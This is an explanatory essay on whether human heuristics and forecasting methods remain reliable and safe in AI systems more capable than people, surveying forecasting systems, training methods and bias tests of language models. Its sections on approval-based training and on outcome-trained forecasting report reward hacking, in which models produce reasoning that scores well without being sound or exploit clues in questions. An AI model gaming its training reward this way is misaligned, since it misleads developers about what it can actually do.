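# Human-derived decision procedures in AI systems more capable than humans

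## Three sources of a decision procedure: human practice, training on outcomes, and formal theory

A decision procedure is the series of steps by which a person or machine gets from what it knows to a forecast, plan or verdict. People have developed many, such as rules of thumb, planning routines and ways of weighing testimony, all shaped by human memory, speed and the situations people face. Developers now build some of these procedures into AI systems, which outperform people on a growing number of tasks. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep such systems from causing harm, have not settled whether a procedure taken from people stays accurate and safe in a system more capable than they are.

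### One bridge, three forecasts

Suppose a government has approved a bridge, the engineers promise to open it in 50 months, and a minister wants to know the chance that they will.

A good human forecaster starts by looking up how similar projects turned out, setting aside most of what is particular about this bridge. Planners call this reference class forecasting, and it doesn't require looking at the design drawings. The consultancy Oxford Global Projects compiled the figures for the British Department for Transport in *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals*, a 2020 revision of older guidance. Of 54 bridges and tunnels, about six in ten opened late. The median overrun was 4 per cent of the planned time, and 80 per cent of the projects overran by 40 per cent or less. These figures give the minister about a 40 per cent chance of opening on time, a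 middle estimate of 52 months, and an estimate of 70 months if she wants to be 80 per cent sure.

Reference class forecasting is a human-derived procedure, meaning that developers take it from the way people reason. Its record is fair. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, a comparison of 107 major projects, found that the average cost overrun fell from 38 to 5 per cent after the method was introduced. More realistic budgets would produce that drop, but so would overly generous ones. *Reference class forecasting*, by Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, still lists the method's validity and limits among the open questions.

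The question can also be given to a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a huge number of adjustable values. Training adjusts those values only according to how accurate the network's forecasts prove. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), a network reads about an event and outputs a probability *p* that it will happen. Once the outcome is known, the network receives a reward of −(*p* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The formula does not specify whether to use records of past bridges. The network may come to rely on base rates, or on turns of phrase in press releases that tend to precede delays, and training favours whichever scores better. The resulting outcome-trained procedure does not come from human instructions about how to forecast, and usually nobody can write it down.

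The third forecast starts from the axioms of probability. Bayes' rule, which follows from them, determines how much a new fact should change an earlier estimate. Suppose the estimated chance of opening on time is 40 per cent, and the foundations fall behind in the first year. If this happens in 30 per cent of projects that finish on time and 75 per cent of those that finish late (both invented figures), the chance of opening on time drops to (0.4 × 0.3) / (0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.75), about 21 per cent. Engineers use such calculations. For example, Oxford Global Projects cites a bridge whose Bayesian cost forecasts beat both the estimate built from the project's own details and the one based on past projects.

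The axioms supplied only the last step, however. People chose the reference class behind the 40 per cent, and the other two figures also have to come from outside the axioms. A full formal theory of reasoning is a mathematical account that derives the whole method of predicting, planning or deciding from stated principles. Producing one is much harder than applying Bayes' rule to the bridge example.

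### The score and the method

The squared error in the network's reward, which forecasters call the Brier score, is a standard for judging forecasts. It is not a way of making them. If the true chance of an opening on time is *q*, a forecaster who reports *p* can expect a penalty of

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The last term does not depend on the reported probability *p*, so the average penalty is lowest when *p* equals *q*. If *q* is 0.4, the average penalty is 0.24 for an honest report of 0.4 and 0.49 for a report of 0.9. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. The minister could use it to score all three forecasts, but a good score would not show how a forecast was produced.

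A sound standard does not guarantee a sound method either. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to search a news archive and report probabilities at several dates before an event resolved. They divide the model's shortfall into evidence it failed to find and evidence it found but converted into the wrong probability. Two forecasters with the same score can therefore need different repairs. They also show that dividing rewards by their spread within a group of attempts, a routine step in training, can shift the probability that training favours even though the scoring rule has not changed. In their experiments, this step made the probabilities worse but left the choice of the most likely outcome about as accurate as before.

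*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a cruder failure, in which forecasts can drift towards 0 or 100 per cent after enough training on outcomes. This is probably a sign that the model is not searching and reasoning properly. The drift makes sense because every past event either happened or did not, so a network that has in effect memorised its training questions scores best with forecasts of 0 or 100 per cent.

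### Language models and how developers train them

Most of the systems at issue are language models, which are neural networks that developers train to predict the next fragment of text across a very large body of mostly human writing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, explains the underlying technique, deep learning. Data pass through layers of connected nodes, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections when the network makes mistakes. Nobody writes the resulting rules by hand, and researchers still understand them poorly.

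Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts instead of on examples. The model produces several answers to a question, a scoring rule rates them, and the algorithm makes the better-rated ones more likely. Many models also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers first obtained these steps by adding a phrase such as "Let's think step by step" to the question, and later trained models to produce them.

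A procedure that works in training may fail elsewhere. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in which a system learned a procedure, or developers tested it, and those in which someone uses it. Ye and colleagues trained on events up to February 2026 and tested on events from March to May, which is a mild shift. Applying a table of projects dating back to 1931 to a bridge that robots assemble from a new material would be a severe one. Distribution shift can affect both the human rule and the trained network, and greater ability does not by itself remove the problem.

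### Rules, imitation and approval

Human methods reach a machine by three routes, and each goes wrong in its own way.

Somebody can write down the rule an expert follows. A written rule is open to inspection, but it tends to omit what the expert does without stating it. Oxford Global Projects had data on 5,294 completed projects from Network Rail, which runs Britain's railways, but declined to use them for forecasting new lines because most were small maintenance and enhancement jobs, with a median size of £650,000. A program that could do the arithmetic of reference classes but couldn't judge which projects were similar could easily have chosen the largest dataset. The most ambitious plan of this type comes from Conjecture, an AI company that proposed to build systems "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess" out of parts that engineers understand. Its case rests on people's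 long experience of where human thought works tolerably and where it fails, not on human thought being especially sound.

Developers can also train a model to imitate human reasoning. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) describes the usual method. Each question in the training data has an answer and a rationale, which a human expert has typically written, and training makes the model more likely to produce the rationale and answer when given the question. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek-AI objects in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that this gives the model human biases and limits its performance to the level of the examples. The claim about biases is hard to dispute, but the limit is less certain, because a model that learns from many experts might average out their individual mistakes.

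The remaining route is approval. People, or a model that stands in for them, rate individual steps of reasoning, and reinforcement learning favours the steps that rate well. Training can then produce steps that rate well but are unsound. AI researchers call this kind of exploitation of a flawed score reward hacking. DeepSeek-AI avoided all learned raters, including raters of individual steps, for its mathematics and coding tasks because it had seen reward hacking in large training runs.

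Another weakness of approval is that the written steps may not produce the answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports that on some puzzle tasks, models trained on outcomes wrote reasoning that had little influence on their answers. Training the models without any written reasoning raised accuracy by a similar amount. On such tasks, a human who approves every line has not approved the procedure the model used. The same experiments suggest a partial remedy. Giving the models a small set of good worked examples before the outcome training made the reasoning influence their answers considerably more.

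### Reliable is not the same as safe

Reliability is how often, and over what range of situations, a procedure gives accurate or successful results. Safety is whether it avoids severe harm, including when its results are wrong. For example, a forecaster might predict the opening dates of new bridges correctly 99 times in 100, and a transport ministry might therefore let it schedule the demolition of old crossings. If its one error cut an island off from its only road to a hospital, the forecaster would be reliable but unsafe. A program that always advises keeping the old crossing open for two years past the promised date would be safe but unreliable, because it strands nobody even though it is nearly always wrong about when the new bridge will open.

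Engineers learned from accidents that reliability and safety are different. Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, observes in MIT News' *Q&A with Nancy Leveson* that accidents increasingly arise from interactions among components that meet their requirements and have not failed. *Is There a Direct Correlation Between Reliability & Safety?*, an article on a trade site, quotes her book: "High reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety." The article's writer, who has worked in reliability for over thirty years, accepts this but still expects the two to go together more often than not. He may well be right about factories, but for an AI system that acts on its own conclusions, evidence of accuracy is a poor substitute for evidence about what happens when things go wrong.

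### Where machines are ahead

The question has practical importance because machines already outperform people at some tasks, including chess, where they passed the best humans long ago. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that leading general-purpose systems match or exceed experts on standardised tests in a range of subjects, from undergraduate law and chemistry to graduate-level science, and in forecasting the best systems of 2026 are about level with the best people. "Superhuman" here means better than the best humans at a stated task, which is a higher bar than matching an expert on a test.

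The same systems perform unevenly. The safety report lists false statements, weaker results in less common languages, and trouble with unfamiliar interfaces and unusual problems. A summary of the report by the German news outlet heise adds trouble with counting objects and reasoning about physical space. The evidence stops before December 2025, so some of these weaknesses may have shrunk since. The unevenness matters more than any single weakness, because a system can be far better than its human teachers at one step of a plan and worse than them at the next.

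### Most systems are mixtures

Hardly any current system takes its decision procedure from only one of these sources. DeepSeek-AI, for example, set out to develop its January 2025 models without human reasoning examples but ended up adding them back.

DeepSeek-AI built R1-Zero by taking a base language model and rewarding it only for correct answers and for laying out its reasoning and answer in the required format. During training, the model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. It reached 86.7 per cent when the developers combined several attempts at each problem, far above the average human competitor. The responses also grew longer, with more checking and more changes of approach. DeepSeek-AI presents these habits as ones the model developed by itself, and no one taught them directly. But the base model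 had already absorbed a great deal of human writing, in which people check their work. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) cites evidence that rewarding correct answers may activate or rearrange abilities the base model already has more than it adds new knowledge. If so, much of what looks like a procedure learned from outcomes is a selection from human procedures.

R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For its successor, R1, DeepSeek began with imitation of thousands of examples in a conversational, human style, applied reinforcement learning, ran another round of imitation, and finished with reinforcement learning that rewarded correctness, helpfulness and harmlessness together. A bonus for keeping to one language made the reasoning more readable but slightly reduced performance. The developers used preference-based rewards only in the last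 400 of the final round's 1,700 training steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. The helpfulness rater learned human preferences only indirectly, from comparisons made by an earlier DeepSeek model.

Other developers combine the same ingredients. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists imitation of instructions, human feedback and checkable rewards as the common parts of current training recipes, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes automatically checkable rewards as central to the reasoning systems of 2024 to 2026. In forecasting, *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes earlier work that trained models to imitate human-style chains of thought, selected because they had led to better Brier scores than a prediction market.

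### Two questions

Human-derived decision procedures raise two questions. The first, which is at least partly empirical, is whether they stay reliable and safe when a system applies them with more knowledge, speed and search than any person has. The second is where to put research effort. If human methods might fail, or if nobody can tell what has replaced them in a trained network, there is a case for developing formal theories of prediction, planning and decision that are not based on human practice. AI safety researchers disagreed openly about this case in 2017. Training on outcomes complicates both questions because the resulting procedures can displace human methods inside a system long before anyone has a formal theory to replace them.

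## Why human heuristics work, and what changes for a more capable reasoner

A heuristic is a rule that ignores part of the available information and still gives good answers in the setting it fits. Reference class forecasting is one, since a forecast for a new bridge, for example, ignores nearly everything about that particular bridge. Whether a system with more data, memory and computing power than people have should use such a rule depends on why the rule worked for people.

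The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that people seldom look for the best option. Instead they "satisfice", meaning they set a standard and take the first option that meets it. A house buyer who wants three bedrooms within half an hour of work buys the first such house she sees. Simon called this bounded rationality, and he attributed the limits partly to the mind and partly to the problem. *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) explains that chess has a best line of play, but neither a grandmaster nor a computer can find it because there are too many sequences of moves to check.

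### One good reason

Simon's account leaves open that anyone with enough time might do better without heuristics. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues tested this with a rule called take-the-best. Suppose someone has to say which of two towns has more people, and knows four facts about each (the towns and figures are invented).

| Cue | Validity | Northport | Eastham |
|---|---|---|---|
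| Airport | 0.90 | yes | yes |
| Top-division football team | 0.85 | yes | no |
| University | 0.70 | no | yes |
| Trade fair | 0.65 | no | yes |

A cue's validity is how often it is right when it gives an answer. If there are 60 pairs of familiar towns in which only one town has a football team, and that town is the larger one in 51 of them, the validity is 51/60, or 0.85. Take-the-best checks the cues in order of validity and stops at the first one that separates the towns. Northport and Eastham both have airports, so the rule moves on to football, picks Northport and never checks the university or the trade fair. Another rule, tallying, counts all the cues equally and picks Eastham by three to two. Multiple regression, the standard statistical method, estimates a separate weight for each cue from past data and adds up the weighted cues.

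Gigerenzer's group compared these methods on 20 real data sets, including one on dropout rates in Chicago high schools. Each method was fitted to part of the data and tested on the rest. Take-the-best predicted new cases most accurately on average, though it used only 2.4 cues per decision and the other two methods used 7.7. Tallying came second, and regression, which fit the training data most closely, came last. Decision theorists had guessed that take-the-best would come out 5 to 10 percentage points behind.

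In later tests on city populations, take-the-best also beat a neural network and several methods that build decision trees. These results show that using more information doesn't always improve a prediction. They don't show that a simple rule would beat a modern system, because the tests used small datasets and networks that are tiny by current standards.

### Why scarce data favour simple rules

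Gigerenzer and Brighton explain the results with a standard decomposition from statistics:

total error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias is the gap between the truth and a method's average prediction across all the samples it might have received. Variance measures how much its predictions change from one sample to another. Noise is the variation that no method can predict. A flexible method has low bias because it can fit almost any pattern, but for the same reason it fits accidents of the sample. When Gigerenzer and Brighton fitted curves to samples of 30 daily temperatures from London, the most flexible curves matched the samples best, but a moderately flexible one predicted the other days best.

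An invented example shows how large the effect can be. A transport ministry wants to predict how many months late a project will finish, using ten independent warning signs with equal variance. Five of the signs matter twice as much as the others, and together the ten explain a quarter of the variance in delays, which is 100. Equal weights misstate the importance of every sign, which adds 2.5 to the squared error no matter how many past projects the ministry has on record. Estimating ten separate weights from *n* past projects avoids that bias but adds roughly 750/*n* in variance, compared with about 75/*n* for equal weights, which need only one overall scale. With 50 projects, the avoidable error is therefore about 4 for equal weights and 15 for separate ones. The two methods are equally accurate at about 270 projects, and separate weights are better with more.

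Early research suggested that tallying does well when the cues explain no more than half the variation, when there are ten or fewer cases per cue, and when the cues overlap. The performance of take-the-best is harder to predict. Gigerenzer and Brighton built an artificial setting in which the rule had no bias but still performed worse than a more elaborate version of itself, because its variance was higher.

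A statistician can also choose a middle course between equal weights and fully separate ones. She can estimate the weights and then pull them towards one another, strongly when records are few and less as they accumulate. If she judges well how far to pull them, this does at least as well as either extreme. A reasoner with scarce data therefore needs restraint, but doesn't have to use a human rule of thumb to achieve it.

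### Formulas against experts

Simple formulas also do well against professionals. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared statistical forecasts with human ones, mostly by clinical psychologists, for outcomes ranging from academic success to violence. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case, even though they used only some of the information the clinicians had. In the 1970s Robyn Dawes and others found that equal or even random weights in such formulas predicted almost as well as regression weights, and sometimes better.

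Experts err partly because they are inconsistent. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, a 2009 article by Kahneman and Klein, describes an experiment in which 29 clinicians judged from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The tests came from 861 patients whose diagnosis was known independently. The experimenter, Lewis Goldberg, fitted a formula to each clinician's judgments and then tested both on new cases. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because a formula always gives the same answer to the same case and a clinician often doesn't. A machine that imitates a human can therefore outperform that human, although it will keep any error the human makes consistently.

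Yet some experts have very good intuition. Klein studied fire commanders who usually considered a single plan, ran through it mentally and acted on it. Other researchers found that nurses in neonatal intensive care could detect dangerous infections before blood tests turned positive. Kahneman had spent his career documenting faulty intuition and Klein had studied intuition that worked, but they agreed on two conditions for trusting such judgements. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, and the expert must have had a chance to learn those cues through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. The expert's confidence is a poor guide, since people feel just as sure when neither condition holds.

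Many of the professions in which formulas outperformed experts fail one of these conditions. The online teaching text *19 Expertise* notes that recruiters and admissions officers rarely find out how their choices turned out. Long-range political forecasting fails the other condition. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts did no better at it than untrained newspaper readers, and Kahneman and Klein conclude that it is impossible.

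Both conditions also apply to machines. Developers can give a network far more practice than any nurse gets, as long as they have outcomes to grade it with, but practice doesn't make an irregular environment regular. Long-range politics is less clearly irregular than Kahneman and Klein suggest, because it might contain valid cues that are too faint or too scattered for a person to learn.

### The cost of thinking

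Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths, two cognitive scientists, turned Simon's idea into a calculation that they call resource-rational analysis. Of all the procedures a mind could run, the rational one is the procedure with the largest value of

expected benefit of the answer − cost of the computation.

Suppose a person estimates a quantity by starting from a number already in mind that is 16 units from the truth. Each round of thought halves the error, and she counts the effort of a round as equal to one unit of error. The first three rounds reduce the error by 8, 4 and 2 units. A fourth would reduce it by 1, which only offsets the effort, so she may as well stop. Her answer is still 2 units off in the direction of her starting point, which looks like a bias but is the best use of her effort. For a machine that needs a hundredth of the effort per round, the same calculation supports ten rounds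 and leaves an error of less than 0.02.

Gigerenzer and Brighton argue that saving effort doesn't fully explain why heuristics work, since their simple rules outperformed the alternatives even when there was no penalty for using more information and computation. A machine with ample computation therefore has no reason to use shortcuts that people take only to save effort, but it still has reason to use those that protect against errors from scarce data, unless it has more data.

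### What changes with more data and computing power

A human planner with a filing cabinet was right to count warning signs, giving each equal weight, but a system with records of 100,000 comparable projects would lose accuracy by copying her method. With that many records, separate weights bring the avoidable error in the ministry's forecasts below 0.01, while equal weights leave it at 2.5. That is only about 3 per cent of the total error, because most of the delay is unpredictable either way, but the ministry gets nothing in return for it.

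Other heuristics remain useful because the problem is too large for any computer to search completely. A typical chess position offers about 35 legal moves, so looking four moves further ahead, counting both players' moves, multiplies the number of lines by about 1.5 million. A computer a million times faster than today's could therefore look fewer than four moves further if it checked every line. It would still need some rule for judging unfinished positions, though not necessarily one that people use. Scarce data can also limit a more capable reasoner, since faster chips don't provide more examples if only 50 comparable bridges exist.

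A heuristic can also fail because a powerful system changes the conditions the heuristic depended on. When the main road jams, drivers who know the town take a side road. Suppose the side road can carry 500 cars an hour. Fifty local drivers an hour get through without trouble. If a navigation system sends 2,000 drivers there in an hour, 1,500 are still queuing at the end of that hour, and the last of them waits three hours. The shortcut worked because few people took it, and no amount of traffic data from that period would reveal the problem.

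The system's operators can at least see from the queue that something has gone wrong. Kahneman and Klein retell the case of an early twentieth-century physician who could not see the harm he was doing. He often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid, and confirmed his hunches by feeling their tongues. He didn't wash his hands between patients, so he gave them the disease and his predictions came true. An AI system that predicts which builders will go bankrupt could build an excellent record in the same way if banks cut off credit to the builders it names. Its forecasts would be reliable but unsafe to use, and further training on outcomes would reinforce the pattern.

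### Human biases in language models

Language models learn mainly from human writing, so they may pick up human shortcuts without the human limits that justified them. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, lists this as one source of bias in models, along with network designs that make the order of information matter and training on ratings from biased people.

Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, tested 45 models on 220 decision scenarios, in thousands of variants. The models gave answers consistent with a human bias in 17.8 to 57.3 per cent of cases, and larger models generally gave fewer such answers. However, some of these answers are easy to defend. One example in the paper treats preferring a certain 100 coins to a gamble worth 150 on average as a bias, but many careful people would take the 100.

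In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave models from 2023 and 2024 classic psychology experiments, and the results differed for beliefs and preferences. On ten questions about beliefs, Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro gave two rational answers, the small version of its successor gave five, and the large version gave ten. Answers about preferences became more human instead. Anthropic's Claude 2 matched the typical human choice on one of six questions, and the later, larger Claude 3 Opus matched it on four. Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback teaches models human preferences along with human manners. Six questions are too few to establish a trend, but the explanation is plausible because raters can reward a preference they share without noticing it.

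Models' beliefs have continued to improve. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, asked six recent models questions such as how likely someone who tests positive is to have a condition, if 1 per cent of people have it and the test detects 90 per cent of cases but also flags 10 per cent of people without it. The answer is about 8 per cent, but people often guess far higher because they neglect how rare the condition is. All six models came close to the correct values, including Qwen3-8B, which is small enough to run on a personal computer.

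Anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate, has been more persistent. In Jhang's experiment, models saw a number described as randomly generated before they estimated a factual quantity. Qwen3-8B's estimates moved almost as far as the random numbers did, while those of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 barely moved. GPT-6.1 Sol's result may partly reflect recall, though, because it could already recall many of the answers. Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one sharply reduced the effect in Qwen3-8B but increased it in gpt-oss-120b.

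In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) tested seven models, most of them from 2025, on business decisions with no answer they could have memorised. Some versions reasoned at length before answering and others didn't. An irrelevant number shifted their choices by an average of 16 per cent of the answer scale, in the same direction as it shifts people's, an effect known as anchoring. The reasoning versions were no less biased, and the bias did not reliably shrink when a model reasoned for longer. If anchoring came from cutting thought short to save effort, longer reasoning should have reduced it. Kahneman and Klein instead attribute human anchoring to what the number brings to mind. Asking people whether German cars cost more than $100,000 makes them think of luxury cars, so even careful reasoning starts from a skewed sample. Something similar may happen in a language model,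 but Kraishan's test had only five scenarios per bias, and the Claude model's reasoning averaged no more than about 620 tokens.

Several other biases appeared in the models in the opposite direction from the human bias. Describing the same options as gains or as losses shifted the models' choices by about a third of the scale, opposite to the way it shifts people's. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) reports a similar reversal for sunk costs, the tendency to persist with something because of money already spent, in all but one of the models tested. An auditor who looked only for the human error would pass these models, even though irrelevant wording still affects their decisions.

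Good results on famous puzzles can mislead in the same way. People often rate a detailed story as more probable than one of its parts, though it never can be. Three of the five models in *OptimismBench* (2026) never made this mistake in English, and the worst made it 10 per cent of the time. A less familiar test checked whether the models' probabilities rose and fell consistently with the size of a cause. All five got the direction wrong in 28 to 33 per cent of comparisons.

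## Forecasting: human methods and the systems that now match the best forecasters

Forecasting gives the clearest test of human methods in machines, because events eventually settle each question. The results also show which people are most worth copying. During the 2010s, American intelligence agencies sponsored tournaments in which volunteers put probabilities on world events. The psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock found that some volunteers were consistently more accurate than the rest, and the best became known as superforecasters. According to the Hindustan Times, Mellers and her colleagues reported in 2015 that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could tell what would happen from what wouldn't as reliably as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead.

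### How the best human forecasters work

Suppose a prime minister has just lost her majority in parliament, and a superforecaster wants to estimate the chance that her government will still be in office in nine months (all the figures here are invented). The forecaster starts with the base rate, as in reference class forecasting. If 26 of 40 comparable minority governments lasted another nine months, the forecaster starts at 65 per cent.

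Then she breaks the question up. The government would fall if the opposition called a confidence vote and the smaller parties joined in. She puts the chance of a vote at 60 per cent and the chance that the smaller parties would then join in at 50 per cent, so the chance of both is 30 per cent. In the other 70 per cent of cases, the prime minister might still call an early election, perhaps one time in ten, which adds 7 per cent. That leaves a 63 per cent chance of survival, close to the base rate, so neither figure looks badly wrong.

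She then adjusts for the specifics of the case. A difficult budget vote is due in the autumn, so she lowers her forecast to 58 per cent. Two months later a small party signs a pact with the government. She thinks a government that will last is twice as likely to get such a pact as one that will fall, so Bayes' rule doubles the odds from 58:42 to 116:42, or 73 per cent. She will revise the figure again whenever there is news. Finally, she averages her forecast with those of four colleagues, who have 55, 65, 80 and 82 per cent, and reports 71 per cent.

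The squared error of an averaged forecast is never larger than the average squared error of the individual forecasts, though it can be larger than that of the best one. If the government survives, the five forecasts have an average squared error of 0.094, while the combined forecast has a squared error of 0.084. The difference, 0.010, equals the variance of the five forecasts, and it is the same if the government falls.

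The Brier score, the squared error averaged over many questions, is zero for a perfect forecaster and 0.25 for anyone who always answers 50 per cent. It rewards calibration, which means that events given a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time. Calibration is of little use, though, unless the forecaster can also tell likely events from unlikely ones. If 35 per cent of the events in a set happen, someone who answers 35 per cent every time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.23. Someone who correctly gives half of those events a 10 per cent chance and the other half a 60 per cent chance is also calibrated, and scores a better 0.17.

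### Telling a model to forecast like a person

The easiest way to give a language model these habits is to describe them in the prompt, the text that the user gives it. Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* with PaLM 2, a Google model whose training data ended in July 2022. They used 78 later events from a prediction market among Google employees, where people trade on whether an event will happen and the price serves as a probability.

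When asked only for a probability, the model scored 0.122, better than the market's 0.133. All the human strategies made its score worse. It scored 0.156 when it started from base rates, 0.155 when it argued both sides, and 0.190 when it broke the event into parts.

The plain prompt probably did well because the model gave low probabilities to nearly everything, and about three quarters of the events did not happen. Pratt and colleagues also asked the model about the opposite of each event. On average, it gave the event 25 per cent and the opposite 60 per cent, though the two should add up to 100.

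To remove this advantage, they scored the events that happened separately from those that didn't and averaged the two results. The market then came first with 0.175. A simulated crowd of personas (0.186) overtook the plain prompt (0.196), and base rates came last with 0.254. But this weighted score is no longer strictly proper. When a quarter of events happen, a forecaster who knows only that and honestly reports 25 per cent each time gets 0.31, while one who reports 50 per cent gets a better score of 0.25. The weighted score therefore penalises the caution that base rates encourage, which may explain part of the base-rate prompt's poor result.

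Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, including Tetlock and Mellers, ran a larger test in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025). They compared 37 prompts with a plain request on four models from 2024, using 100 questions from ForecastBench, a public test of forecasting systems. The questions resolved after the models' training data ended. The table shows the change in Brier score from the plain request, so a negative number is an improvement. The models' scores averaged between 0.21 and 0.23.

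| Instruction | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Say in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur | −0.014 |
| Start from the historical frequency of similar events | −0.011 |
| Imagine how the forecast could turn out right or wrong | −0.008 |
| Break the event into parts | +0.007 |
| Start from a prior and update it by Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 |
| Propose several answers, evaluate them and select one | +0.033 |

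In the main analysis, which allowed for differences between questions and between models, only the two harmful effects at the bottom were statistically significant. A simpler analysis also found the top two gains significant. With the Bayesian prompt, the average forecast was 20 percentage points away from 50 per cent, up from 13, so the models made bolder forecasts without any new information. Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that the models copied the form of Bayesian updating without doing the reasoning. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of eleven analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus, reports the same pattern for prompts with "Bayesian" in their titles, though from a small sample.

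In a second experiment, Schoenegger and colleagues combined the promising human methods into one long prompt and added two of OpenAI's early reasoning models. The combined prompt improved scores by 0.009, which could easily be due to chance. A prompt written by superforecasters made scores worse by 0.023.

A description is evidently a poor way to transfer a method, but this doesn't settle whether the methods themselves suit a machine. A person who follows the advice about base rates looks up the records, whereas these models had to answer from memory. Asking a model for a historical frequency it can't recall adds another guess to the forecast.

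### Building the methods into a system

Developers have since moved the human methods from the prompt into the system's design. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, from the investment firm Bridgewater. Ten copies of a language model research each question independently, choosing each new search based on what they have already found. A supervisor, also a language model, then reads the ten lines of reasoning, looks for disagreements and runs further searches to settle them, for example by checking a disputed base rate. If the supervisor is highly confident in its revised forecast, the system uses that forecast. Otherwise, it uses the average of the ten original forecasts.

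The last step is a statistical correction called Platt scaling. It multiplies the logarithm of the odds by a constant, which Alur and colleagues set at √3:

log(*p*′ / (1 − *p*′)) = √3 × log(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

This turns the 71 per cent for the imaginary government into 82.5 per cent. The change lowers the expected penalty only if the original forecasts were too close to 50 per cent. If 71 per cent was right, the change adds 0.013 to the expected penalty. Alur and colleagues found that language models' forecasts do have this bias, and they suspect that training on human approval taught the models to hedge.

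They measured what the steps contributed on 498 ForecastBench questions.

| Version of the system | Brier score |
|---|---|
| No search | 0.1230 |
| Search, average of ten runs | 0.1140 |
| With the supervisor added | 0.1125 |
| With the statistical correction added | 0.1076 |
| Superforecasters (median forecast) | 0.1110 |
| General public (median forecast) | 0.1451 |

The supervisor helped only because it could search. When Alur and colleagues had a model read the ten forecasts and give its own without searching, it scored 0.1168, worse than the simple average, because it gave too much weight to outlying opinions.

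Most of this design is human-derived. Good teams of forecasters research a question independently, look for base rates, discuss their disagreements and average their estimates, and the developers wrote that routine into the program. The correction also comes from research on how to combine forecasts. A machine can follow the routine far more thoroughly than a team can, since nobody could set ten isolated experts to work on every question. The reasoning within each run is harder to classify, because most language models mix procedures from several sources.

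The system's score was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. The test was mostly retrospective, however, so a search could turn up articles written after the events. Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65 per cent of search results contained such later information. Excluding every suspect answer hardly changed the score. On a harder set of 322 questions about politics, economics and technology, the system scored 0.126 and the market price 0.111.

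### Training on outcomes and on prices

Other developers train models on outcomes without prescribing a forecasting method. For *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues used language models to turn about 248,000 news articles into 52,183 questions with short answers, such as a name or a place. The model being trained answers each question and estimates the probability *q* that its answer is right. It scores 1 − (1 − *q*)² for a correct answer and −*q*² for a wrong one.

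Used alone, this score discourages the model from exploring hard questions. A model with a 10 per cent chance of being right can expect at most 0.01, barely more than the zero it gets for claiming no confidence. If every correct answer earned a further point, the expected reward would rise to 0.11, so even an unlikely answer would be worth attempting. Rewarding correct answers alone made calibration worse, so Chandak and colleagues combined the two rewards. Their model, small enough to run on a good personal computer, became competitive with much larger commercial ones in both accuracy and calibration. They also found that some draft questions revealed their answers. Training without removing these clues made the model worse at forecasting, possibly because it learned to look for them.

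A single outcome is a noisy training signal, even when the question is clean. Someone who gives a fair die a one-in-six chance of landing on six is right, but takes a penalty of 0.69 whenever a six comes up, while someone who was certain of a six takes none. It takes many rolls to tell who forecasts better. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, therefore trained small models on the current prices of the 512 busiest questions on Polymarket, a prediction market, instead of waiting for the outcomes. After training, a very small model came closer to the market prices than Anthropic's much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet did.

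Market prices are a smoother target, but they reflect the judgments of people and, increasingly, bots. A model trained on them learns the crowd's answers but not its reasoning, and will repeat the crowd's mistakes. Levy also graded the models against prices, so the result shows agreement with the market but not whether the forecasts were more accurate. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that Metaculus tuned a prompt until a model's forecasts matched those of the site's human community. The tuned prompt came closer to the community's forecasts than the original did, but in a live tournament it scored 2.76 points per question, compared with 4.71 for the original.

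### The results of 2026

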